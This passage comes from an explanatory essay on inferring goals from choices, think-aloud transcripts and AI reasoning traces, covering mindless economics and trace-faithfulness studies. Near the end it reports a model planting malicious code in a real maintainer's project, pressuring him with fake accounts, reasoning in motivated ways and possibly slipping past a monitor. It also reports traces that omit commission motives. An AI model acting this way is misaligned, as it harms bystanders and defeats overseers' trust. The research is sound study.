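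The extra reading may have been a way of getting an overview. Reisen and colleagues acknowledge that some students may also have had no definite strategy and constructed one when the experimenter asked. Students had a reason to do this, because they earned a franc or more for each choice their rule predicted, whether or not the rule described what they had been thinking. The experimenter had also reminded them of some of their earlier choices. A fairer test of self-knowledge would check whether an outsider given the same reminders and payment could write an equally good rule.

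Even an accurate decision rule doesn't establish what the students wanted from a phone. Reisen and colleagues asked how the students chose, and the students could answer that correctly without mentioning their goals.

### Automated analysis of spoken thoughts

Researchers used to avoid large think-aloud studies because somebody had to transcribe and classify everything people said. When Wurgaft and colleagues studied people playing the Game of 24, two members of the team took 8 hours and 15 minutes to code 50 attempts. At that rate, the 4,947 attempts in their analysis would have taken 816 hours. Instead, the team used speech recognition to transcribe the recordings and a language model to turn each transcript into a diagram of the calculations the person had tried. The model coded all the attempts in less than two hours for $74. It agreed with the human coders somewhat less than they agreed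 with each other.

The diagrams helped explain some of the failures. People solved only 20% of the problems that required division, compared with 59% of the others, and 47% of those who failed a division problem had never tried dividing. Their answers alone would not have distinguished them from people who tried division and got it wrong. But some of them may have considered dividing without saying so. The researchers discarded 1,240 of the 6,400 recordings because they contained nothing relevant to the game, even though the software had reminded people to keep talking.

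Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, used spoken thoughts to decide between explanations of the same choices. They had recordings of 72 people thinking aloud before each of 19 choices between gambles. For each person, a language model wrote small programs that might have produced the choices, and repeatedly tried to improve on the best one. In one version the model received only the person's choices, and in the other it also received transcripts of their speech. The researchers scored each program on ten choices left out of the model's instructions.

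Adding the transcripts improved the score for 59.7% of participants, and the average improvement was larger than chance would explain. The transcripts came from other gambles, so the programs could not have done better simply because people announced what they were about to choose. For 69.4% of participants, the best program was also of a different type. Xie and colleagues distinguish three main types:

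- **Integrated utility:** the program combines the possible gains, losses and probabilities of each gamble into a value, then compares the values.
- **Explicit comparator:** the program works directly with the difference between the two gambles' values.
- **Rule-based operator:** the program applies conditional rules before combining the information.

Most notably, 57% of the people whose best program had been an explicit comparator shifted to integrated utility.

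The improved scores are evidence that what people say contains information about how they choose, beyond that in a few of their choices. The changes of type are harder to interpret because the search for programs depends partly on chance, and Xie and colleagues do not report how often the best type would have changed if they had repeated the search with choices alone. They ran each search ten times and kept the best result, which reduces this problem but may not remove it. They also used the ten withheld choices to guide the search, so those choices were not a completely fresh test, although this was true of both versions.

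A person's decision mechanism can also change without their goal changing. Suppose one gamble is worth 50 to someone and another is worth 40. An integrated-utility program compares 50 with 40, while a comparator calculates a difference of 10. Both choose the first gamble, and the person wants the same thing in either case. The researchers also had no independent measure of what each participant wanted, so they could not check whether the programs, or any goals the participant mentioned, matched it. Shah and colleagues' maze experiments showed that a model can predict actions better while learning less about the goal behind them.

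Researchers could test whether people state their goals accurately by assigning the goals, as in the bargaining experiments. They could pay some participants for their own earnings and others for the total earned by both players, record them all thinking aloud, and have readers who did not know about the payments judge which goal each participant was pursuing. They could then repeat the test with participants who earned a bonus for misleading the readers.

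## The argument that only choices count

Two Princeton economists, Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, would deny that people's spoken thoughts can count for or against an economic theory, even if an experiment showed that those thoughts were a good guide to goals the researchers had assigned. They wrote *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008) in response to colleagues who wanted to use psychology and brain scans to correct standard economic models, but their argument applies to any evidence that is not a choice.

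### The argument in four premises

1. Economic theories are about choices, because economic data consist of choices.
2. A new theory based on other evidence either predicts new choices or does not.
3. If it does, economists can test it by observing choices.
4. If it does not, whatever it adds to the old theory is "vacuous".

According to the extracts in Noahpinion's *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015), Gul and Pesendorfer conclude that once economists know what a theory implies about choices, the evidence that first suggested the theory "becomes irrelevant".

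They do not mind where economists get their ideas. Schipper (2009), in *How Mindless is Standard Economics Really?*, quotes an example from their own theory of temptation. Someone who wants a vegetarian lunch in the morning, but expects to crave a hamburger by noon, may pick a restaurant that doesn't serve hamburgers. This psychological idea predicts that people will sometimes prefer a shorter menu to a longer one, which the usual theory of consumers does not predict. Economists can test the prediction by offering people a choice between restaurants with and without hamburgers, without asking about cravings.

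*The Idea of Neuroeconomics*, the slides of a talk on the argument, gives an example of a theory that adds less than it seems to. Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed that people judge options as gains or losses compared with a reference point. A person may refuse to sell a mug partly because giving it up would hurt. In the version on the slides, the reference point is the option the person ends up choosing. For a finite set of options, this theory permits exactly the same choices as a simpler one, in which people can compare any two options but their comparisons need not be transitive. They might be indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, yet prefer A to C. An economist who cares only about choices can therefore leave out the pain of loss without changing any prediction about them.

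### Why someone might accept it

Gul and Pesendorfer's rule prevents economists from adding a psychological story to a model and treating the story as a discovery. It also prevents confusion between different meanings of the same term. The slides contrast a claim that fear, acting through the amygdala, drives much risk-averse behaviour with a textbook definition of risk aversion as a property of a utility function. By the textbook definition, someone who turns down fair bets is risk averse regardless of what happens in their amygdala. Econlib (2006) agrees with this part of the argument and compares it to dismissing a claim that a study of cats had disproved a theorem about prime numbers.

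Gul and Pesendorfer also hold this view because they worry about officials overruling people for their own good. They call the welfare analysis of neuroeconomics, the field that combines economics with brain research, "a form of social activism". Suppose an official has a brain scan that supposedly shows a smoker does not really want to smoke. The smoker cannot prove the official wrong by buying more cigarettes, because the official already regards those purchases as mistakes. If welfare means getting what one would choose, the official cannot dismiss the purchases this way. Bernheim, who has also assessed neuroeconomics, worked with Antonio Rangel on a framework that likewise defines welfare directly by choice, so nobody has to identify a person's underlying objectives.

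Noahpinion objects that choices alone don't measure welfare, because someone still has to decide whether to add up everyone's utility or look only at the worst-off person. A commenter replied that this concerns how to combine people's welfare, whereas Gul and Pesendorfer were discussing how to assess each person's. The commenter is right, but equating even one person's welfare with their choices is a moral decision. The worry about officials is a good reason to let people have what they choose, but it doesn't show that people always choose what they want.

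### Is economics only about choices?

In reply to the first premise, Camerer writes in *The case for mindful economics* that "there is no debating a definition". If economics is the study of choices by means of choices, then a search log is not economic evidence, but it may still be evidence about the person. Dietrich and List add that sciences regularly gain new kinds of evidence as their instruments improve, and they see no reason why economics should be an exception. Gul and Pesendorfer could answer that psychologists already study evidence other than choices. That is a reasonable division of labour, but it does not make such evidence irrelevant to a question that both fields study.

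Schipper argues that standard economics has never kept to Gul and Pesendorfer's definition. If a sealed box selects x when offered x and y, then by that definition x is better for whatever is inside. If we then learned that the box contains a machine, most of us would feel tricked into talking about its welfare. We could not have discovered this from its choices, because for any person choosing from a finite set of options, someone could write a program that makes the same choices. Economists who apply welfare analysis only to human beings are therefore relying on evidence other than choices.

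Gul and Pesendorfer might reply that deciding whom a theory covers is different from testing it. That seems a fair defence of their view of testing, but not of their definition of welfare, which would apply to the machine as well.

Schipper also proves that no procedure can determine for every machine whether its choices satisfy a given set of consistent axioms. The proof uses a machine that first runs some other program and starts choosing only if that program finishes. A procedure that could always determine whether such a machine's choices satisfy the axioms could also determine whether any given program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved that no procedure can do that. This result gives little support to process evidence, though, because it holds even for someone who can read the machine's entire program.

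### Choices that nobody has made yet

The third premise, that choices can test any theory that predicts new choices, is true, but it does not make other evidence irrelevant. Researchers may still learn something from it, especially before they have observed the choices that would settle the question.

Crawford makes a similar reply about games. Economists who used only choices would have to assume that players are in equilibrium and explain any departures by unusual preferences. But if the players had misjudged one another, those preferences would predict their choices in a new game only by coincidence.

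The guessing games show how this can happen. In the game with targets of 1.3 and 0.7, an L2 player expects the partner to guess 420 and so guesses 1.3 × 420 = 546, whether or not the player has checked the partner's limits. If the partner's lower limit were 500 instead of 300, the computer would raise a guess of 420 to 500. An L2 player who checks the limits would then guess 1.3 × 500 = 650, while one who ignores them would still guess 546. Researchers could have suspected this difference from a search log of the first game, before anyone played the second.

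Gul and Pesendorfer can reply that the second game would have revealed it anyway, so the log only saved time. But saving time can matter a great deal. Camerer points out that a regulator deciding whether to permit a new product has to forecast how people will respond to it before they can buy it. The log likewise helps forecast choices before people make them, provided that people who skip the limits in one game also skip them in the next. This does not always hold, since Participant 309 in Crawford's experiments stopped skipping them after the fifth game.

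Caplin and Dean (2008), in *Economic Insights from "Neuroeconomic" Data*, treat Gul and Pesendorfer's argument as a "litmus test" that process research has to pass. They accept that researchers should build models in which the new data have a definite role, instead of using the data to comment on existing models. But they think the second premise oversimplifies the problem, because economists choose among a huge number of possible models, and process data can help them decide which to consider. For example, people sometimes choose differently from the same set of options, or stick with whatever they already have. Economists usually attribute the first pattern to changing preferences, but a person with fixed preferences could show both patterns if they searched in a different order each time.

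Caplin and Dean's evidence may be compatible with Gul and Pesendorfer's argument, because participants in the experiments on provisional choices knew that the computer might pay out any of their selections, which made each selection a choice. Crawford similarly notes that people open Mouselab boxes voluntarily and consciously, so economists can analyse search as a rational decision. These experiments are easier to reconcile with the argument than a brain scan would be, but they also make the boundary between choice and process look less important than the argument requires.

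Caplin and Dean's second example is purely neural. Many neuroscientists think dopamine release reflects how much better or worse an outcome was than expected. Caplin and Dean turn this idea into conditions that data could violate. If people know which prize they will get, the dopamine response should be the same for every prize. If one prize produces a larger response than another when both come from the same lottery, it should do so for every lottery that offers both. And if a prize produces a larger response when it comes from one lottery than from another, so should every other prize the two lotteries share.

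If the conditions hold, researchers might use the signal to work out what a person had expected. *Neurally Revealed Preference and Beliefs over Resolving Uncertainty*, by Bucher, Yan and colleagues, describes a project with a similar aim, based on activity in a brain region called the ventral striatum. Because a person's choices depend on both goals and beliefs, measuring beliefs separately would narrow down what the goals could be. But this would work only if the signal tracks expectations, which the person's choices alone would not establish.

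Camerer offers a case in which brain data predicted choices. Most people prefer a bet with known odds to a similar bet with unknown odds, and economists measure the strength of this preference with a number. Ming Hsu and colleagues estimated it from people's choices and found that people with a weaker aversion to unknown odds had less activity in the orbitofrontal cortex. They extrapolated this relationship to patients with damage to that area, assigning them no activity there, and predicted a value of 0.85. The estimate from the patients' choices was 0.82.

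This answers Gul and Pesendorfer's complaint that neuroeconomists had no example of observing such a number through brain imaging. But the researchers needed choices both to interpret the brain activity and to check the prediction. Gul and Pesendorfer could therefore accept the result and say that all the testing relied on choices. In 2015, Noahpinion rejected the logic of their argument but could think of hardly any successful contribution from neuroscience to economics, and thought psychology's contributions had been real but modest.

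### Theories that predict the same choices

The fourth premise is that a theory adds nothing if it predicts no new choices. Noahpinion gives a counterexample from finance. Returns on shares are slightly predictable over long periods, perhaps because investors' aversion to risk varies or because their expectations are irrational. Share prices depend on both risk aversion and expectations, so prices alone cannot distinguish the two explanations, but a survey of investors' expectations might.

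If survey answers turn out to help predict prices, Gul and Pesendorfer can say that the theory did predict new choices, so the third premise applies to it. But their conclusion would still be wrong, because an investor using the theory would need survey answers to make each forecast. The answers would still be relevant after economists had worked out what the theory implied. The same is true of any theory that uses search or response times to predict people's choices.

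Dietrich and List's more basic objection to the fourth premise is that it confuses the evidence for a theory with what the theory is about. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. Two accounts of an ancient society might predict the same pots and still differ on who held power. Behaviourists, who treat preferences as redescriptions of behaviour, must deny that two accounts of a person's preferences could differ in this way. Mentalists can say that one account is right even if nobody has found a way to tell which.

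Dietrich and List compare preferences and beliefs with electrons, which physicists know only by their traces, such as trails of droplets in a cloud chamber. In an earlier version of their paper, they argue that Occam's razor allows us to believe in something unobservable if the best-confirmed and simplest theory requires it. Psychologists and linguists reasoned the same way decades ago. Noam Chomsky argued that it would be hard to explain how children learn to speak without supposing that they have innate abilities for processing language, since they hardly ever make certain kinds of grammatical mistake.

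A behaviourist can reply that this comparison makes preferences seem better supported than they are. Occam's razor may justify believing that people have goals, but, as Armstrong and Mindermann argued, we cannot use it to determine which goals they have. Mentalism is therefore a reason to look for more evidence, but we still need an assumption linking that evidence to goals.

Mentalists can accept one of Gul and Pesendorfer's points. Dietrich and List agree with them that economists should not replace preferences and beliefs with descriptions of brain activity. The mind and the brain are different levels of explanation, and economists can study the mind without reducing it to the brain.

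### Predicting choices and learning goals

An economist who wants to know how many phones people will buy at a lower price may not need to know why they buy them. If two theories make the same predictions for every price that matters, the economist can use either. The argument is strongest in cases like this, although process evidence may still help predict purchases at prices that nobody has tried.

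The argument is much weaker when someone wants to know what a person's goal is. Two people might both refuse to sell their mugs, one because she loves hers and the other because he would feel a pang on giving his up, though he would forget about it by the evening. According to the slides, Kőszegi and Rabin think the feeling of loss is real but that people give it too much weight because they overlook how quickly it will pass. If both people make the same choices, the fourth premise implies that the difference between them is meaningless, but a friend would want to know which of them loves the mug before advising either to sell.

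Gul and Pesendorfer's treatment of mistakes has a similar weakness. American visitors to London sometimes look left before crossing, as they would at home, and step in front of a car coming from the right. Gul and Pesendorfer suggest that the strategy of crossing only when no car is coming may be unavailable to these visitors because of a "subjective constraint". Camerer objects that the visitors are able to look right. He compares the error to the Stroop task, in which people asked to name the colour of a word's ink tend to read out the word instead. In both cases, people must make an effort to override a habit, so visitors distracted by a phone call should make the mistake more often.

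For predicting accidents, an economist could describe the effort as a constraint and keep the usual language. But we can't tell from a visitor's steps alone whether they result from a constraint or from a wish to be hit. We reject the second explanation partly because we know how habits work, which is knowledge about the process. The visitor's other choices, such as jumping back from the car, also count against it, but only if we assume that those choices aren't the mistaken ones.

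The best argument for relying only on choices is that researchers can design new ones to reveal a hidden goal, as the theory of temptation does with menus. For example, a friend could offer to look after the bank card on payday for the buyer who saves before payday and spends after it. A buyer who accepts probably wants to save, and one who refuses probably wants the expensive phone. This is good evidence, and often easier to interpret than a record of someone's eye movements. But it assumes that the buyer is thinking clearly when the friend makes the offer. A buyer who gets anxious about spending whenever money is short might also hand over the card, then regret it when they cannot buy the phone they wanted.

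### A buyer with a lookup table

Could two decision makers always make the same choices but have different goals? The philosopher Ned Block raised a similar question about intelligence in his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. He described a machine whose programmers have stored every sensible typed conversation that could take place in, say, an hour. Whenever a person types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and replies with the next line. It could talk sensibly about anything, but Block argued that it would have no intelligence of its own, because all the intelligence in its answers would be the programmers'. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how it is produced. He did not think anyone could build such a machine, but his argument required only that it be possible in principle.

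A machine that buys phones this way would be easy to build. Six phones can form 63 non-empty sets. Programmers could ask a thrifty buyer to choose a phone from each set, then store the answers in a table with 63 rows. Schipper's program for copying a person's choices works the same way. The buyer compares prices to save money, while the machine looks up the answer in the table, but both always pick the cheapest phone.

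The philosopher Daniel Dennett is the best-known defender of interpretationism, the view that someone has whatever goals and beliefs best explain and predict their behaviour, on the assumption that they are broadly rational. Dennett thought goals were real patterns in behaviour. He imagined Martians who could predict every movement of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares in General Motors. If they did not see that the broker wanted to buy shares, they would miss what this order had in common with one placed with different movements or words. But if two sets of goals and beliefs predicted everything a person would do equally well, Dennett thought there might be no fact about which was correct.

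An interpretationist could say that the machine wants cheap phones in the same sense as the buyer does. But 63 purchases are a narrow range of behaviour, and someone who wants to save money also compares rents, asks about refunds and complains about price rises. A table that covered all of this would be too large to build in practice. Even a table for ten purchases in a row would need about a billion billion rows if each choice could depend on the sets offered earlier. Any machine of a practical size that behaved like a thrifty person in general would have to work out its answers, probably by comparing prices. This reply does not refute Block's argument, since he asked only what is possible in principle.

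Interpretationism also offers Gul and Pesendorfer only limited support, because hesitating, looking and opening boxes are behaviour too. The thrifty buyer may take longer when two prices are close, while the machine may find every row equally quickly. An interpretationist could take this difference into account even when the two make the same choices.

A realist about goals holds that a goal is a state inside the decision maker that helps to cause what they do. In the philosopher Jerry Fodor's version, wanting something involves representing it internally, in a way that plays the right part in producing action. On this view, the machine does not want to save money, because nothing in it represents money or compares prices. Two decision makers could also make the same choices in every possible situation and still have different goals, if different internal states caused those choices.

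Realism fits the case of the mugs better, because the difference between the owner who loves the mug and the one who only dreads parting with it seems to be a fact about the owners, not about how we describe them. Realists, however, have difficulty saying which internal state is the goal. Armstrong's observer could follow all the wiring of a decision maker and still swap the labels "beliefs" and "preferences", and would have the same trouble with a brain.

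The two views disagree only about decision makers who behave identically in every possible situation, and nobody observes every situation. Suppose the shop adds a seventh phone. The thrifty buyer compares its price with the other prices, but the machine's table has no row for any set that includes the new phone. An observer who had seen how the buyer and the machine chose could have predicted this difference, but someone who had seen only the 63 choices would have no reason to expect it.

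## Reasoning traces of AI models

The machine with 63 stored answers never has to work anything out. A language model choosing among the same six phones usually does, and many models now write down part of their working before they answer. AI researchers call this text a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. A shopping assistant might write:

> Budget is $200, so B, D or F. D has the best battery. Wait, the customer mentioned taking photos of their children, so the camera matters more. F, then.

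The trace reads like a transcript of someone thinking aloud, and it suggests that the model's goal is to find a phone that suits the customer. But suppose the assistant was also told that the shop earns a commission on phone F. A model trying to earn the commission would make the same recommendation and could write the same sentence about photos.

### How a trace differs from thinking aloud

A model's reasoning trace can help produce its answer, whereas people who think aloud mostly put into words what they would have thought anyway. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and everything it has written so far affects the next token. A person multiplying 17 by 45 in their head has to remember that 7 times 45 is 315, but a model can write the 315 down and use it later. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small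 models on arithmetic word problems. On problems that took 15 steps, a model that wrote out its steps got 98.8% right, compared with 24.7% for one trained to give only the answer.

Training also affects what a trace contains. According to Puduppully and colleagues, the developers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero rewarded it for correct answers in the right format, without directly considering the content of its traces. Such training favours any text that leads to correct answers, whether or not the text describes how the model reached them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that training that targets the traces themselves can also make them less informative.

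Researchers can cut off a model's reasoning trace after any sentence, or delete or rewrite a line, and run the model again from that point. To do the same with a shopper who mentioned the rent, they would have to make the shopper forget the rent and choose again.

Mistakes also look different in models' traces than in people's transcripts. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) compared 192,000 traces from 18 models with 1,346 transcripts of people thinking aloud. When people went wrong, their transcripts became incoherent and contained more remarks about what they did and did not know. The models' incorrect traces were still highly coherent, so coherence is weaker evidence of correct reasoning in a trace than in a person's transcript.

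A trace contains only the part of the process that the model writes down. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the set of tasks GPT-6 Astra can do without any trace "is greatly expanded". People outside the company may see even less, since *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that some OpenAI models show users only a summary of the trace.

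Having a model write a reasoning trace can change its decision, as the arithmetic problems show, so a trace is poor evidence of how the model would have decided without it. Models can also influence what their traces reveal. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 at controlling its chain of thought.

Using a reasoning trace as evidence of how a model reached its answer assumes that the trace is faithful, meaning that the stated reasoning matches the computation that produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) distinguishes the link between the computation and the trace from the link between the trace and an outside monitor, each of which can fail. Inferring a goal requires a further assumption, because a model recommending a phone could accurately report that it compared cameras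 without revealing whether it did so to please the customer or to justify the phone that earns a commission.

### Planting a hint

Researchers can test whether a trace leaves out an influence by adding the influence themselves. They give a model the same question with and without a hint, see whether the hint changes the answer, and then check whether the trace mentions the hint.

Suppose the shopping assistant recommends phone F in 20 of 100 conversations when its instructions don't mention the commission, and in 60 of 100 when they do. If mentioning the commission never stops the model from recommending phone F, it accounts for about 40 of the 60 recommendations. If only 10 of the 60 traces refer to the commission, then at least 30 traces leave out something that changed the recommendation.

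Yanda Chen and colleagues ran tests of this kind on reasoning models in 2025. Puduppully and colleagues cite their work as evidence that traces can omit important causes of an answer. The design resembles Nisbett and Wilson's stocking experiment, in which position affected people's choices but nobody mentioned it. Researchers can also repeat the same conversation with a model many times to estimate a hint's effect on its answer to a single question, rather than across a group of shoppers.

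An omission shows that the trace is incomplete, but it does not establish the model's goal. The assistant in the example might be trying to earn money for the shop, or it might have taken the mention of a commission as an instruction to recommend phone F. A trace that includes every planted hint is also limited evidence of faithfulness, because a model might report obvious hints and still leave out influences that nobody planted.

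### Stopping the trace early

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, tested whether models had already settled on an answer before they finished reasoning. They cut each trace after every sentence, had the model answer immediately, and recorded how its answer changed as it received more of its own reasoning. The results for Qwen3-4B, a small model, were:

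| Task | Answer changed at least once | Share of the trace after the last change |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a software tool | 2.3% | 41.3% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 41.4% | 35.7% |
| Writing a search query | 46.5% | 64.7% |
| Numerical problems | 80.6% | 42.6% |

The last column evidently covers only questions on which the answer changed. On the other questions, the model would have given the same answer before writing any reasoning.

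The paper's title fits some of these tasks better than others. When choosing a tool, the model almost always kept its initial answer, but on numerical problems it usually changed its answer at least once. Datta and colleagues' headline figure is that answers changed on 32% of questions. This is an average over these very different tasks, and it seems to exclude changes that lasted only a few sentences.

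Reasoning that a model writes after settling on an answer may be a rationalisation or a check. A shopper who immediately spots the cheapest phone might still check the other five, ready to switch if one were better. Datta and colleagues trained a simple classifier to detect when a model's answer had settled, and used it to stop the reasoning early. This saved about 500 tokens per question and reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points. Most of the later text therefore made no difference to the answer, though a little of it did.

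If a model would have given the same answer without a reasoning trace, the trace may still describe its reasons correctly, because the model may have used those reasons internally before writing them down. But the model did not need an accurate trace to reach its answer, so the trace needs support from other evidence, like an explanation that a person gives after choosing.

### Following a belief and a move through a trace

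When a model plays a game, its trace may help show whether it made a move because of its goal or because of a belief about its opponent. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model play 250 games of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 5 and the other got 0. The model saw up to ten previous rounds and was told to consider its own long-run interest.

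The model played against five fixed opponents. One always cooperated, one always defected and one moved at random. The fourth, tit for tat, began by cooperating and then copied the model's previous move. The fifth, grim, cooperated until the model defected once, then defected forever.

After each sentence of a trace, the researchers stopped the model and asked it two multiple-choice questions: what kind of opponent it faced and which move it would make. They recorded the probability the model gave each answer. Asking people such questions while they think aloud could change what they do next, but here the researchers were in effect questioning a copy of the model, so the original trace was unaffected.

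| Opponent | Correctly identified, before and after the trace | Probability of the best move, before and after | Point in the trace where the belief settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 91%, 96% | 34%, 94% | 29% |
| Always cooperates | 2%, 88% | 27%, 83% | 40% |
| Random | 0%, 26% | 32%, 87% | 67% |
| Grim | 10%, 21% | 41%, 88% | 82% |
| Tit for tat | 49%, 51% | 71%, 35% | 88% |

The intended move settled much later, at a median of 98% of the way through the trace. Datta and colleagues found early commitment, but they looked for the last change in the model's answer, whereas Tirapongprasert and colleagues looked for when its probabilities stopped moving. A model whose probability of defecting was still rising from 80% to 95% would count as committed only by Datta and colleagues' measure. The game may also require more reasoning than choosing a tool.

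For every opponent, changes in the model's belief predicted later changes in its intended move better than changes in the move predicted later changes in the belief. This alone does not show that the belief caused the move, because something else could have affected the belief first and the move afterwards. The researchers also deleted sentences one at a time to see which ones affected the later text. In one round against the opponent that always cooperated, deleting a sentence about the opponent's record of cooperation changed the model's predictions for later sentences in which the model settled on the opponent's type. Once that belief was firm, the model took as few as five sentences to decide to defect.

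The trace suggests that the model defected because it expected the opponent to cooperate whatever the model did, which fits its instruction to pursue its own interest. An observer who saw only this defection might have thought that the model was protecting itself from a hostile opponent.

Defecting against tit for tat has a different explanation. Once both players are defecting, the best move depends on which opponent the model thinks it faces. Under the model's instructions, each round has a 70% chance of being followed by another. If the opponent is playing tit for tat, switching to cooperation earns 0 points in the first round and 3 in every later round, for an expected total of 0.7 × 3 / 0.3 = 7. Continuing to defect earns 1 point per round, for an expected total of 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3. If the opponent always defects, cooperating earns nothing.

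After ten rounds of mutual defection, the history is equally consistent with a tit-for-tat opponent and one that always defects. The model increasingly mistook the first for the second, and its average probability of defecting rose from 0.55 in the first ten rounds to 0.73 in the last ten. In 94.6% of the rounds that ended with the wrong belief about the opponent, the model had held the right one earlier in the trace. An observer who saw only its moves could have mistaken this error for a lack of interest in cooperation.

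This interpretation assumes that the model's answers reveal beliefs it was already using. A question that lists tit for tat as an option might introduce the idea into its reasoning. The link between the stated belief and the later move is some evidence against this, but the trace may still omit part of the reasoning. The researchers found concepts such as exploitation in the model's internal activations in many rounds whose traces never mentioned them.

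### Checking whether the written steps are valid

Puduppully and colleagues tested whether the steps in reasoning traces were valid, using problems in which a program could check every step. In one problem, the number of manatees in a marsh and the number of salivary glands in a manatee are both 21. A trace that uses the number of manatees where it should use the number of glands still gets the right total, but the program marks the step as invalid.

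The researchers trained a model with 124 million parameters on valid traces for problems of up to 15 steps, then tested it on longer ones. At 15 steps, 0.5% of its correct answers came with an invalid trace. The share rose to 7.5% at 20 steps and 31.6% at 23. About half of the invalid traces at 23 steps had no errors in form or arithmetic, so a reader could have found the mistake only by comparing the trace with the problem.

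They also trained models on damaged traces. In one version they scrambled the tokens of the opening sentences, and in another they replaced each trace with one from a different problem.

| Training traces | Correct, up to 15 steps | Correct at 15 steps | Correct at 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% |
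| From other problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% |

The model trained on other problems' traces did slightly worse than the one with no trace, so the text it wrote probably didn't help it. It still answered most of the shorter problems correctly. None of the partly scrambled traces passed the check, yet they clearly helped the models that wrote them at 15 steps. Most of the text after the scrambled opening was still well formed, so a trace that fails the check could still be informative to a reader.

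An invalid trace can also be faithful, because if the model did use the wrong quantity, a trace that shows this mistake is accurate. Puduppully and colleagues acknowledge that they tested validity rather than faithfulness, and that results from such small models may not apply to the most advanced ones.

In another of their experiments, the model trained on valid traces almost never calculated anything the question did not require. It could have planned its work around the question, or it could have just worked to the end of a chain of calculations. Both required the same steps in training, because every training problem asked for the last quantity in the chain.

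To separate these two aims, the researchers kept the problems the same but asked about other quantities. On 20-step problems that the model answered correctly, the share of traces with unnecessary calculations rose from 0.4% to 3.7%. In larger problems with more irrelevant facts, it rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Almost all of the extra calculations led towards the end of the original chain. The model usually stopped when it had what the question asked for, but the original traces alone would have given a reader no evidence that the two aims could lead to different calculations.

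### Trace length and response time

People usually respond soon after they decide, but a model may keep writing long after its answer has settled, so the length of a trace is not equivalent to a person's response time. On questions where its answer changed, Qwen3-4B wrote an average of 760 tokens after the last change. Length also depends on how developers set up the model. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-OSS-20B wrote 584 tokens after its answer last changed at its high-effort setting and 284 at its medium setting. A long trace may therefore reflect the effort setting instead of a close decision, much as a slow response may come from caution instead of indifference between the options.

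The point at which an answer settles is closer to a decision time. In the repeated games, the model's belief settled early when the opponent was easy to identify and late when it was hard, much as people answer easier questions faster. But this pattern concerns how hard an opponent is to identify, not how strong a preference is. To use settling time to measure a model's preferences, researchers would need to show that its answers settle earlier when one option is worth much more to it than another. They may not need such a measure, since they can give a model the same choice hundreds of times and count its answers, though they would still have to make assumptions about the noise.

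### Reading intent after an attack

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise. The model tried to plant malicious code in a software project run by a real person who had nothing to do with the exercise, and created fake accounts to pressure that person into accepting it. Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as "personas", or simulated characters. If it believed this, the attack would be much weaker evidence that it was willing to harm real people.

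Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this explanation by replaying the attack without internet access. Models on long tasks periodically replace their full history with a summary. The researchers inserted into the summary up to 16 facts indicating that the project's maintainer was real and unconnected to the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

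When given about four of these facts, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. But it continued the attack in all 25 replays that included all 16 facts. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in three of 25 replays. If a mistaken belief had been the only cause, correcting it should have stopped the attack.

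This inference assumes that the belief the model states when questioned is the one it uses while working. A question about whether an attack would harm a real person may prompt the model to consider harm. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap mostly disappeared for three of the six models that had shown a gap between their answers and their actions, but it remained clear for Mythos 5.

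Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasons Mythos 5 gave when it said that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project. Many human programmers have such a file, so its presence is not evidence that the maintainer is simulated. The researchers found 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that would let the model carry on. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task.

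The one-sidedness of these arguments is weaker evidence of a motive than it seems. Because the maintainer was real, we would expect more bad arguments for the false conclusion that the maintainer was simulated than for the true one. The evidence would be stronger if the model also argued badly that a simulated maintainer was real when that conclusion helped it finish a task. Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models, which is a better reason to suspect a motive because a lack of ability does not explain them.

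Traces also helped explain why some models did not attack. In 100 other simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider 60% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 never did. In its traces, Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that attacking would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5 mostly wrote about practical obstacles, such as being unable to carry out the attack. If these were the models' actual reasons, GPT-5.5 might attack when the obstacles are removed, while Opus 5.5 would not. Researchers could test this by making the attack easier.

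The same traces could have misled a monitor. Anthropic found that its monitoring system would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in a similar incident because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions seem justified. Still, Järviniemi and colleagues call their analysis of traces "crucial" to understanding the AISI incident.

### What observers can still learn

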